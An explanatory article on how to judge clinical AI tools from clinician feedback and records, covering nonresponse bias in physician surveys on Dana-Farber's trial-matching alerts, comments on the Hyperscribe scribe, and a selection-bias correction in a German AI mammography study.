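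The emails did not measurably increase enrolment. In the email group, 2.20 percent of patients joined a treatment trial, compared with 2.03 percent in the control group, a difference of 0.18 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.25 to 0.58). Most of these patients never triggered an alert, so the 2,127 whom the models flagged at least once are more informative. Among them, 18.1 percent enrolled in the email group and 18.5 percent in the control group. The email group did better on one secondary measure, consent to a trial among patients who started a new therapy (27.5 percent against 23.3 percent). But the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and enrolment among these patients did not clearly differ between the groups.

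A correct prediction removes only one obstacle to joining a trial. In an earlier pilot that Kehl describes, nurses found 451 of 525 flagged patients ineligible, and only five patients enrolled. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem* (2026), the oncologist Charles Jiang argues that a physician with a perfect match still faces hours of work before speaking to the patient. Mazor and colleagues also suspect that many oncologists at an academic centre already knew the trials in their field. Physicians can therefore agree with the AI's prediction even when the email changes nothing for the patient. Without a control group, a hospital could easily have mistaken the survey's favourable answers for evidence that the emails worked.

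### Emails, patients or physicians

| What is counted | With feedback | Total | Response rate | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 254 | 2,136 | 11.9% | How many of the AI's alerts did a physician judge? |
| Patients | 207 | 1,102 | 18.8% | For how many patients did a physician judge at least one alert? |
| Physicians | 76 | 151 | 50.3% | How many of the users gave any opinion? |

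The email rate is the right one for judging the AI's performance, because each email is one output that can be right or wrong. It is also the rate to compare with ChatEHR's 1.6 percent, which is a share of interactions. Using the 50.3 percent rate would make Dana-Farber's physicians look about 30 times as responsive as ChatEHR's users, instead of about seven.

The patient rate helps show whose care the feedback covers, for instance whether a hospital has heard anything about patients with rare cancers. But a patient who was the subject of three emails counts as covered after one answer, so this rate overstates the share of alerts that someone judged.

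The physician rate measures what share of the users gave feedback. Feedback from 76 physicians represents the staff better than the same number of answers from five enthusiasts would. Responding physicians gave an average of 3.3 answers each, but as at UCSF, a few people may have supplied much of the total.

The physician rate also tends to rise the longer a project runs, even if the share of emails answered stays the same, because a physician counts as a respondent after a single answer. The 151 physicians received an average of 14 emails each. If every email had an 11.9 percent chance of an answer, a physician with 14 emails would have an 83 percent chance of answering at least one. With 28 emails, the chance would be 97 percent.

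None of the 151 physicians opted out of the emails. Unlike the survey, the opt-out data cover all of them, but they are weak evidence of approval because deleting an unwanted email is as easy as opting out.

### What the 254 answers cover

In the survey, physicians judged whether the patient's disease made it reasonable to consider a new treatment. They answered yes in 181 cases (71 percent) and no in 44 (17 percent). In the other 29 (11 percent), they said they had already changed the treatment in the past week, which confirms the AI's prediction but means the email came too late to help with that decision. By the physicians' account, the AI was therefore right in 83 percent of rated cases, and both right and on time in 71 percent.

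Mazor and colleagues describe a yes as agreement that the patient was likely to change treatment soon. That is a stronger claim than the survey's, because a physician can think a new treatment is reasonable to consider and still expect to keep the current one. In Kehl's slides, the question is whether the patient was likely to change treatment in the next 30 days, and the results are slightly different: 79 percent yes, 2 percent already changed and 19 percent no.

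Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, give a compact formula for worst-case bounds. If R is the response rate and Q the share of respondents who gave a certain answer, the share among everyone lies between

R × Q and 1 − R × (1 − Q).

With R = 0.119 and Q = 0.827, physicians would have confirmed between 10 and 98 percent of all 2,136 alerts. Using the physician rate of 0.503 as R would be a mistake, because a physician who answered one email gave no opinion on the emails they left unanswered. Someone who made it would get bounds of 42 and 91 percent, and might conclude that the AI was right at least two times in five.

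Armstrong and Overton point out that knowing the direction of the bias can narrow the bounds a great deal. If Dana-Farber knew that physicians were no more likely to agree with the unrated alerts than with the rated ones, the upper bound would fall from 98 to 83 percent, while the lower bound would stay at 10 percent.

### Checking only the disagreements

The researchers reviewed the 44 cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI. In 27, the scans showed a mixed response to treatment or progression that was slow or uncertain. Three patients appeared too ill for a new treatment, and two had progression in the central nervous system. The researchers found no obvious explanation in five cases and a clear false positive by the AI in only one.

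Mazor and colleagues report no similar review of the 210 answers that supported the AI, so the one error found doesn't establish an error rate of 1 in 254, or 0.4 percent. They don't claim that it does. A physician may have clicked yes without studying the scan, or may have wanted to change the treatment for a reason unrelated to the report. If a review had found clear errors in 10 of those 210 cases, the total would be 11 in 254, or 4.3 percent.

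Like the review of the moderate-harm rating for MedAgentBrief, this one-sided check could only improve the AI's score. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA warns that two methods may agree and both be wrong, and it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements. It recommends also checking at least some of the agreements, which makes it possible to correct for verification bias. Dana-Farber could have reviewed all 44 disagreements and a random sample of 50 agreements.

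The trial has a less selective count of false positives. For the screened half of the email group, the research assistant read the records behind all 1,158 candidate emails before any physician could rate them, and judged 46 (4 percent) to be false positives. The published percentages imply that 141 of the 254 answers concerned unscreened emails. At the same rate, those 141 would include five or six false positives, but the review of disagreements found only one. Physicians may have agreed with some emails that were false positives. Or the two reviews may have used different standards, since the research assistant might have counted some scans with uncertain progression as false positives.

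### Screened and unscreened emails

Screening removed 269 of the 1,158 candidate emails but did not raise the physicians' ratings. The physicians supported the AI in 92 of 113 answers about screened emails (81 percent) and 118 of 141 about unscreened ones (84 percent). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points higher for unscreened emails to 7 points higher for screened ones.

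The screening may still have been useful, because the research assistant and the physicians were judging different things. The most common reasons for withholding an email were uncontrolled brain metastases (96 cases) and the lack of a measurable tumour (76). These rule a patient out of many trials, but the physician may still think a new treatment is reasonable. In another 30 cases the patient had already started a new therapy, which counts in the AI's favour in the survey.

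Screening could have prevented disagreement mainly by removing the 46 false positives and the 26 patients who were in hospice or in poor general condition, together about 6 percent of the candidates. Even if physicians would have answered no to all of those emails, removing them would have raised agreement by only about five points, too small a change to detect with 254 answers.

Selective response could also hide a real benefit. Random assignment made the two groups of patients comparable, but physicians chose which emails to answer. If they tend to delete emails about obviously unsuitable patients, the worst unscreened emails go unrated and the two groups' ratings look alike.

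### Comparing rated and unrated emails on later treatment

An outcome that a hospital records for every case can show whether rated cases differ from unrated ones. At Dana-Farber, the natural choice is whether the patient started a new systemic therapy within 30 days, since one of the models was predicting that. Researchers could link each email to the patient's treatment record and compare how often patients started a new therapy after rated and unrated emails. If they did so more often after rated emails, physicians probably answered more readily when the AI was right, and the 83 percent is too high.

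Mazor and colleagues had the data for this comparison but did not report it. They used the treatment records to evaluate the model on all 38,573 imaging reports from the trial period. A new therapy followed within a month for 9.5 percent of all reports and 35 percent of those that the treatment model flagged, so the model was good at finding patients with a raised chance of changing treatment. The 35 percent does not contradict the physicians' 83 percent, because the emails also required signs of progression, some physicians may have changed the treatment later, and a new treatment can be reasonable to consider even if the patient does not choose it. Still, it would be useful to know how much of this large gap comes from selective response.

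The researchers did make a related comparison of trial participation. Among patients whose physicians had answered at least one survey, 28.2 percent consented to a trial, compared with 23.4 percent of patients whose physicians never answered. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and enrolment was about 20 percent in both groups.

This comparison is between types of physicians, not between rated and unrated emails. The published percentages fit groups of 746 and 462 patients, but only 207 patients had a rated email, so at least 539 of the 746 patients in the first group had none. Physicians who answer surveys may also be more interested in research, which would explain a higher consent rate even if the alerts were equally good.

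This example shows how the missing comparison would work, using invented shares of patients who changed treatment, chosen so that the overall figure is 35 percent.

| | Rated emails | Unrated emails |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 254 | 1,882 |
| Patient started a new therapy | 127 (50%) | 621 (33%) |
| Physician supported the AI, therapy started | 121 of 127 (95%) | Unknown |
| Physician supported the AI, no therapy started | 89 of 127 (70%) | Unknown |

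The difference between 50 and 33 percent is well beyond the six points or so, either way, that chance would produce in groups of this size. The margin is somewhat wider in practice because several emails can concern the same patient or physician. The hospital can then reweight the answers by what happened to the patient. Since a new therapy followed 35 percent of all emails, the estimate becomes 0.35 × 95 + 0.65 × 70 = 79 percent, about four points below the raw figure.

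Later treatment, like physicians' use of MedAgentBrief's drafts, is a better basis for comparing rated and unrated cases than a physician's role. A small difference in treatment would still not prove that the ratings were representative. Two patients may both stay on their current drug, one because the AI misread a scan and the other because she declined chemotherapy. If physicians mostly ignore emails based on misread scans, comparing treatments can miss the bias. The email or the survey might also prompt a physician to reconsider the treatment, so treatment may not be an independent check on the ratings.

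### Comparing early and late answers

Survey researchers who have no recorded outcome often compare early with late respondents. Late respondents would have been nonrespondents if the survey had closed sooner, so one might expect them to resemble people who never answer. *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age* (Clarsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2021) dates the idea to 1939. Researchers have also used it with doctors. *The Minimal Clinically Important Difference for Achievement of Substantial Reperfusion*, a survey of physicians about stroke treatment, classed those who answered the first email as early respondents and those who answered the second or third as late.

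Armstrong and Overton turn the comparison into an estimate. They draw a straight line through the average answers of the first and second waves and extend it to the last person who responded. If A₁ and A₂ are the averages, and X₁ and X₂ are the cumulative response rates after each wave, the projected answer of that person is

L = A₂ + (A₂ − A₁) × (X₂ − X₁) / X₂.

The analyst then assumes that all nonrespondents would have answered like this last respondent. Suppose 150 of the 254 answers at Dana-Farber arrived on the first day and 88 percent of them supported the AI, while 104 came later and 75 percent did. This split is invented, but it matches the real total of 210 supportive answers. The cumulative response rates are 7.0 and 11.9 percent, so L is 75 − 13 × 0.41, or about 70 percent. If the 1,882 unrated emails had the same support rate, the estimate for all emails would be 71 percent.

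Another version extends the line to the middle of the nonrespondents. Here it predicts that −27 percent of them would have supported the AI, which is impossible. In the studies that Armstrong and Overton examined, the first wave typically covered 42 percent of the sample, so the line did not have to extend very far. At a response rate of 12 percent, nearly the whole estimate depends on the assumption that late respondents resemble people who never answer.

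The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Armstrong and Overton found that the trend between the first two waves correctly predicted the direction of the bias for 89 percent of the survey questions that had a bias. On questions where experts expected a bias, the method reduced the average error from 4.8 to 2.7 percent. But they mostly checked the predictions against people who answered in a third wave rather than people who never answered. Patient surveys give some further support. *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients' experiences* cites a Norwegian study of 10,912 recently discharged patients, in which those who took longer to reply were less satisfied on five of six scales.

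Comparing early and late respondents can also give false reassurance. Clarsen and colleagues compared almost 16,000 early and late respondents to an online health survey in Norway and found differences of at most 2.6 percentage points in any health measure. They doubt that nonrespondents were equally healthy, because earlier research in the same county had found substantially more illness among them. Lin and Schaeffer, in *Using survey participants to estimate the impact of nonparticipation*, tested the method on child support awards and payments in Wisconsin and found that it failed to detect the true extent of the bias. *Mapping the Evolving AI Preferences and Care Needs in Orthopedic Transitional Care* reports that 80.3 percent of both early and late respondents were willing to use AI, which is only weak evidence about people who never answered.

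People also stay silent for different reasons. In *The Effect of Low Survey Response Rates on Estimates of Alcohol Consumption*, late respondents resembled people who had never replied, but those who had refused were more like the early respondents. Similarly, oncologists at Dana-Farber who never opened the email may have different patients and different opinions of the alerts from those who read it and decided not to answer.

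Mazor and colleagues report no comparison of early and late answers, and one would be hard to interpret here. A physician who answers on the day of the email is making a prediction, while one who answers two weeks later may already know whether the treatment changed, so their answers could differ for that reason alone. The same physician may also answer one email at once, another late and a third not at all, so a late answer may reflect a busy week rather than reluctance. Clarsen and colleagues recommend linking surveys to other records, such as national registers, to learn about people who don't respond. Dana-Farber already had treatment records for the patients in the unrated emails, so comparing their later treatment would have been a better test than comparing early and late answers.

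## Comments without a count of cases: alert feedback and Hyperscribe

Dana-Farber's researchers knew how many emails went unanswered, so they could calculate what share of the alerts physicians had judged. The developers of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe, analysed 107 comments but did not publish the number of visits or clinicians behind them. They took a change in the comments as evidence that the tool had improved. Hospitals had already collected comments for years on a simpler technology, the automated alerts in health records. Their experience shows what comments can establish and when a count of cases is needed.

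### Two ways to comment on an alert

An alert appears when a patient's record meets a rule that hospital staff have written, for instance when a patient about to have heart surgery has not received a certain drug. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville collected comments on such alerts. Clinicians could click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on the alert, or type a comment while overriding it (declining to do what it recommends).

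The study's dates run from January 2019 to June 2022, which is 41 months, although its abstract gives the length as 30. The two health systems displayed about 47.5 million alerts in that time.

| | Face icons | Override comments |
|---|---|---|
| Who can comment | Anyone who sees the alert | Clinicians who are overriding it |
| Effort | Click a face, then type in a new browser window | Type in a box on the alert itself |
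| When the alert team hears | At once, by email | The next day, in a compiled email |
| Comments | 2,639 | 623,270 |
| Comments per 100,000 alerts | 6 | 1,313 |
| People who commented at Mass General Brigham | 1,128 | 35,832 |

Override comments were 236 times as common. Rubins and colleagues suggest this is because the comment box is part of a task clinicians are already doing, and choosing an override reason prompts them to explain it. But many override comments aren't feedback. Clinicians write "Patient discharging today" to justify themselves, or leave messages for colleagues who will never see them. Some typed their passwords. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 68 percent of the typed override reasons at two Saudi hospitals were meaningless characters such as "CCCC". People who take the extra step of clicking a face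 usually have something to say about the alert.

The design of the form also affects how negative the feedback looks. Frowning faces made up 59 percent of the scores at Mass General Brigham and 80 percent at Vanderbilt. Mass General Brigham recorded every click, while Vanderbilt's system was meant to record a score only if the user also wrote a comment. There must have been exceptions, because Vanderbilt had 767 scores and only 606 comments. If annoyed users are more willing to write comments, Vanderbilt's rule would produce a higher share of frowns from the same alerts. Vanderbilt's alerts may also have been worse.

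### How a single comment exposes a fault

One of the health systems had an alert that warned anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact dangerously with anaesthesia. Staff changed the rule to show the alert for every adult so they could take a screenshot for a help document, then accidentally released that version to the whole system. Frowning faces began to arrive within minutes of clinics opening, and the team corrected the rule within four hours. The same complaint came through the IT help desk much more slowly.

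In another case, an alert warned that a patient had not received a beta blocker in the 24 hours before bypass surgery. One clinician overrode it and commented that the patient "already received beta blocker". The team checked the record and found two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker that was missing from the rule's list of drugs. After they added carvedilol, the alert appeared 97 percent less often, which suggests that nearly all of its earlier warnings had been false.

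A comment like this doesn't need to be representative, because it directs someone to a particular record where they can see the fault. Informatics staff interviewed for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* said they often depended on clinicians to report such faults. However, somebody has to read the comments, which takes about an hour every working day at Mass General Brigham. Vanderbilt collected 85,886 alert comments in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a way to summarise them. Five experts rated its summaries of eight alerts as more complete than those by two physicians.

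In both cases, the size of the problem was measured from the system's logs. The comments revealed that the antidepressant alert was broken, but only the logs showed that it had appeared in 2,042 encounters before the correction, compared with an average of 1.5 a day afterwards.

Neither channel can catch an alert that fails to appear, because the icons and the comment box are part of the alert. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that this kind of failure was particularly hard to detect. All four faults that Rubins and colleagues describe involve alerts that did appear.

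### Why comments alone do not give a rate

The number of comments about a fault depends on how often the tool is used and how readily people report, as well as on how common the fault is. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, separate these influences mathematically. In a simplified version of their model, the number of reports C is

C = N × [p × a + (1 − p) × b],

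where N is the number of outputs, p is the share with the fault, a is the share of faulty outputs that people report, and b is the share of sound outputs that people report by mistake. A hospital that has only the comments knows C and none of the other four.

Suppose a hospital receives 20 comments about wrong doses in an AI scribe's notes, all correct, so b is zero. The table shows the share of notes with a wrong dose under different assumptions.

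| Notes written | If clinicians report half of wrong doses | If they report 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 20% |
| 50,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The highest figure is 250 times the lowest. Counting the notes reduces the uncertainty to a factor of ten. To reduce it further, the hospital would have to check notes that nobody commented on.

A count of cases also allows some comparisons between groups. Dai, Gradu and colleagues show that dividing a group's share of the reports by its share of the cases can give a lower limit on its relative risk. If cardiology accounts for 20 percent of a scribe's notes but 35 percent of the error reports, its share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the notes. If the hospital is confident that cardiology produces at most 1.25 times as many reports per error as the hospital average, errors must be at least 1.4 times as common there as on average.

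Regulators have long faced the same problem with reports of harm from medical products. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that its device reports alone cannot show how often an event occurs. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* describes a disclaimer on the agency's 2026 dashboard, which adds that such reports alone cannot show whether a rate has changed over time.

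Even the number of comments per alert, which takes use into account, can be a poor guide to which alert rules have problems. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined 120 alert rules that each had at least ten override comments at the health system now called Mass General Brigham. They found that 62 rules were broken and 13 could be improved. Ranking the rules by comments per alert identified these 75 no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.487. Ranking them by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation, such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", gave an AUROC of 0.723.

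The 75 faulty rules were 27 percent of the 282 that had produced alerts. Aaron and colleagues call this a lower bound because they did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. If all of those were faulty, the share would be 84 percent.

### What Hyperscribe's users reported

Hyperscribe, made by the health-records company Canvas Medical, listens to a visit and turns the conversation into specific changes to the patient's chart, such as a new diagnosis or prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analyses 107 free-text comments, dated September to December 2025, from practices that adopted Hyperscribe early.

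| Subject | Comments | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate chart entries, such as a treatment plan of one sentence | 42 | 39.3% |
| Praise | 26 | 24.3% |
| Recording controls and workflow | 22 | 20.6% |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 16.8% |
| Statements attributed to the wrong speaker | 8 | 7.5% |

Some comments covered several subjects, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

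These comments helped the developers find faults. One clinician wrote that the tool had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The developers traced this to vague instructions about speakers in one of the tool's prompts. They rewrote the prompt and switched to a speech-recognition service better at telling speakers apart. Another clinician couldn't stop a recording while it was paused, so the developers redesigned the controls.

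Error reports fell from 78.6 percent of comments in September to 30.0 percent in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3 to 45.0 percent. The researchers consider this evidence that their process of collecting feedback, fixing faults and testing the fixes produces improvements that users can see.

### Recovering the missing monthly counts

The paper gives no monthly numbers of comments, visits or users, but the percentages restrict what the numbers of comments could be. With at most 107 comments in total, only a multiple of 14 in September can yield both 78.6 and 14.3 percent. For December, only a multiple of 20 fits. The smallest possible counts give wide 95 percent confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples):

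| Type of comment | Published share | Smallest count that fits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, September | 78.6% | 11 of 14 | 52–92% |
| Errors, December | 30.0% | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |
| Positive, September | 14.3% | 2 of 14 | 4–40% |
| Positive, December | 45.0% | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |

Even with these counts, chance is unlikely to explain the fall in the share of errors, which was 49 percentage points, with an interval from 14 to 69. The rise in positive comments is less certain, because the interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 54. These calculations treat every comment as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater if a few clinicians wrote most of them, as happened with the scribe at UCSF.

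The number of error reports could have risen even though their share of comments fell. If clinicians left 14 comments in September and 80 in December, error reports rose from 11 to 24. If they left 84 in September and 20 in December, error reports fell from 66 to 6. The published figures allow either extreme, though both are improbable because the researchers say that the volume of feedback persisted. The figures also don't show whether clinicians used the tool for more visits in December than in September.

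The paper's more specific claims are based on even smaller numbers. Complaints about misattribution fell to two after the developers changed how the tool handles speakers. There were eight in total, so six presumably came before the change. If the tool had handled equal numbers of visits before and after, and nothing had improved, a split at least this uneven would still occur 29 percent of the time.

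### Other explanations for the shift

The mix of comments could have changed because dissatisfied clinicians stopped using Hyperscribe. Suppose clinicians left 28 comments in September: 22 error reports, four positive comments and two requests for new features. These counts match the published percentages. If the people who wrote 19 of the error reports then stopped using the tool and everyone else commented as before, nine comments would remain. Three of them (33 percent) would be error reports and four (44 percent) would be positive. Those shares are close to the published ones for December, even though the tool would not have improved.

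Such departures do happen. An emergency doctor quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges Associated with the Pilot Implementation of Clinical Decision Support* recalled that about half of the first 10 or 15 users of a rural hospital's new system "dropped off fairly rapidly". In the Hyperscribe example, the number of comments would also fall by two thirds, which conflicts with the researchers' remark about volume. New users could replace the lost comments, but they would have to be easier to please than the users who left.

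Fatigue with reporting could also explain Hyperscribe's figures, but only if clinicians tired of complaining sooner than they tired of praising. In at least seven investigations, Hyperscribe's developers concluded that the tool was working as designed and that the customer needed to learn how it worked. A clinician who gets that answer has little reason to complain again, even if the notes stay the same. But people can tire of giving praise too, and thumbs-ups for ChatEHR halved while thumbs-downs barely changed, which shifted its mix of feedback the opposite way, toward complaints.

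Fixing the most noticeable faults can also make complaints fall faster than errors. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, 70.5 percent of incidents involving the reliability of health-record software had been formally reported, but only 29.7 percent of those involving its usability. Similarly, clinicians using Hyperscribe will notice a one-sentence treatment plan but may overlook a missing symptom. If the developers fix the short plans, most complaints could disappear while many errors remain.

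Finally, the request for feedback may have changed. Shah, Hines and colleagues report that clinicians could comment during or after a visit, but they don't say how the tool invited comments or whether the invitation stayed the same. The developers were in contact with users about their complaints. Someone who hears that a fault has been fixed, or is asked whether the new version is better, is more likely to send praise than someone who finds an empty comment box. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists how publicity affects who reports, and why, among the open research questions.

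The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small and may over-represent engaged "power users". They say their aim was to test whether the feedback process works, which does not require a complete list of faults. That is a fair defence of using comments to find faults, but it doesn't show that the tool improved, because the mix of comments could have changed without any improvement.

### Comparison with the 823-case benchmark

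A benchmark in the same paper provides better evidence because it tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases, and its scores do not depend on anyone's willingness to comment. Of these cases, 736 are excerpts from real visits by 168 patients and 87 are synthetic.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) explain the scoring in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. For each case, two clinicians working separately each compared several of Hyperscribe's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a weighted list of what a good note should contain. A language model then scored those two notes against the list three times each. The researchers accepted a list only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. For each new version of Hyperscribe, the language model scored ten notes per case by the weighted percentage of requirements each note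 met.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | More structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Instructions detected section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

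The benchmark makes it more plausible that clinicians were responding to a real improvement, but it provides little evidence that acting on their comments caused it. The median rose only when the developers switched to newer language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It stayed flat across versions 2 to 4, which contain the kinds of changes that the researchers credit with ending complaints about short treatment plans. The researchers also infer that better models contributed more than changes to the prompts or data structure.

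Some of the fixes may still have worked. Only 7.5 percent of comments concerned misattributed statements, and a median barely moves when a fix affects a small share of notes. The weakest notes did improve in version 4, where the lower quartile reached 58.5 percent. The benchmark also can't test everything that clinicians complained about. Its cases start from a finished transcript, so they can't test the recording controls or whether the new speech-recognition service was better.

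Clinicians wrote 5,797 lists of requirements and only 3,060 passed the acceptance test, so the benchmark behind the scores may favour cases in which good and bad notes are easy to tell apart. Canvas Medical funded the work and employs or contracts several of the researchers. The paper doesn't give the dates when practices received the newer models, so readers can't check whether the comments became more positive at that point.

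Canvas could test some of the rival explanations with records it probably already has. It could use monthly visit counts to check whether error reports became rarer relative to use. It could also compare only the clinicians who used Hyperscribe in both September and December, to see how much of the shift remains without departures and new arrivals. If the same people reported fewer errors per visit, Canvas would still need to find out whether they had encountered fewer errors or become less willing to report them.

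## Radiology: complete records and the selection that remains

Radiologists sign a report on every scan, and the software stores the AI's result for nearly every scan it processes. A hospital can compare the two without asking anyone for feedback, and it knows the total number of cases, a figure Hyperscribe's developers did not publish for their own software. Radiologists who never give feedback count as much in this comparison as those who often complain. But where AI is optional, radiologists may choose which scans to read with it. A signed report is also just an opinion, and hospitals check it against better evidence for only some patients.

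### Choosing the AI viewer after seeing the AI's verdict

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared readings with and without AI for 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

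The AI system, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57 percent of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net for the 1.5 percent it classed as most suspicious. If a radiologist using Vara's viewer judged one of these unsuspicious, the viewer showed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report through it. This gave them 260,739 examinations with AI and 201,079 without.

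During the study, the researchers learned in feedback sessions with radiologists and the vendor that radiologists sometimes chose a viewer based on the AI's tag. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which has a tab listing only those, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that suspicious examinations often go to a consensus conference, where notes made in different viewers don't display well together. Another was that, for part of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images of an examination at once.

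The records confirm the pattern, since the AI tagged 59.4 percent of examinations in the AI group as normal but only 53.3 percent in the control group. The researchers could have found this imbalance from the logs alone, but they needed the radiologists' comments to understand it.

This behaviour concentrates suspicious examinations, and therefore cancers, in the control group. In the following invented example, one team reads 10,000 examinations, and AI does not change what the team finds.

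| AI's tag | Read with AI | Cancers found | Read without AI | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,200 | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Not normal | 1,600 | 24 | 2,400 | 36 |
| Total | 5,800 | 24 | 4,200 | 36 |

Among examinations not tagged normal, the team finds 15 cancers per 1,000 with either viewer. But the overall rate is 4.1 per 1,000 with AI and 8.6 without, so AI seems to roughly halve the detection rate.

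### How the researchers changed the analysis

Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan. They simulated data with this reading behaviour and tested several statistical methods on them. Only overlap weighting removed the bias and still left enough statistical power to detect a difference.

Overlap weighting uses the propensity score, the estimated chance that an examination is in the AI group. The researchers estimated it from the AI's tag and the set of radiologists who read the examination. If the score is e, an examination in the AI group gets the weight 1 − e, and one in the control group gets the weight e.

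In the example, the team reads 70 percent of normal-tagged examinations with AI, so e is 0.7. Each of the 4,200 examinations in the AI group has a weight of 0.3 and each of the 1,800 in the control group has a weight of 0.7, so the weighted total is 1,260 in each group. For the remaining examinations, e is 0.4 and the weighted total is 960 in each group. The weighted number of cancers is 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 with AI and 36 × 0.4 = 14.4 without. Both groups now have a rate of 6.5 per 1,000, so the false difference is gone.

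The team's true rate is 6.0 per 1,000, not 6.5, because overlap weighting gives more weight to the kinds of examinations that radiologists split most evenly between the viewers. If a set of radiologists always uses AI for normal-tagged examinations, e is 1 and those examinations get no weight, because there are none read without AI to compare them with. In the German study, some sets of radiologists rarely used the AI viewer and others nearly always did, so the result mainly describes radiologists who used both viewers.

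The researchers chose the two inputs by drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Radiologists differ in skill and in how much they like AI, so the set of readers affects both the choice of viewer and the number of cancers found. Whether a woman has cancer also matters, but nobody knows this for every woman. The researchers used the AI's tag instead, because it correlates with cancer and prompted radiologists to switch.

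Overlap weighting works only if the choice of viewer does not also depend on something in the images that the tag misses. This is another form of the missing-at-random condition for the ratings. For example, a radiologist could open an examination in the AI viewer, notice a lump and switch to the usual software for a closer look. The examination would then count as a control unless the other radiologist used AI.

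The published counts show no sign that radiologists moved the most suspicious examinations out of the AI viewer on a large scale. If they had, the safety net would have flagged a larger share of the control group than of the AI group. Among examinations without a normal tag, it flagged 3.7 percent in the AI group and 3.3 percent in the control group.

### What the weighting did to the results

After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a difference of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was 2.5 percent lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance (interval −6.5 to 1.7 percent).

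One can adjust only for the AI's tag using the study's published counts. This means calculating each group's rate separately for normal-tagged and other examinations, then averaging the two rates, weighted 57 to 43 to match the mix of examinations in the whole study.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers, adjusted for tag | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
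| Cancers, weighted by tag and readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, weighted by tag and readers | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The AI group has a higher detection rate than the control group in all three comparisons. Adjusting for the tag increases the difference, as expected if suspicious examinations were disproportionately in the control group.

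The finding on recalls depends much more on the adjustment for readers. With the tag alone, AI seems to raise recalls by 28 percent. The radiologists who used AI most probably recall more women anyway, and adjusting for this removes the difference. But the weighting also counts radiologists who used both viewers more heavily. If AI raised recalls mainly among those who used it nearly all the time, the weighted result would understate the increase.

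Eisemann and colleagues tested the result in other ways. When they adjusted for individual radiologists instead of sets, detection was 19.0 percent higher and recalls were 1.5 percent lower. Adjusting also for age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist left the 17.6 percent increase in detection unchanged. They also ran a placebo analysis, replacing AI with a fake intervention so that any difference would have to come from bias. The difference was 0.8 percent, which they take as evidence that no confounding remained. But the interval runs from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, so a bias more than half the size of the reported effect remains possible. Some of the researchers work for Vara, but the anonymised data are public, so others can check the analysis.

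These results do not show what share of cancers the radiologists found, because only women with a suspicious result had further tests. About 10 per 1,000 received a recommendation for a biopsy. In the AI group, the safety net displayed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and those women usually had no further tests unless the other radiologist had raised a suspicion. At least 9 percent of all the warnings therefore concerned a cancer. The researchers plan to look for cancers that appear over the following two to three years.

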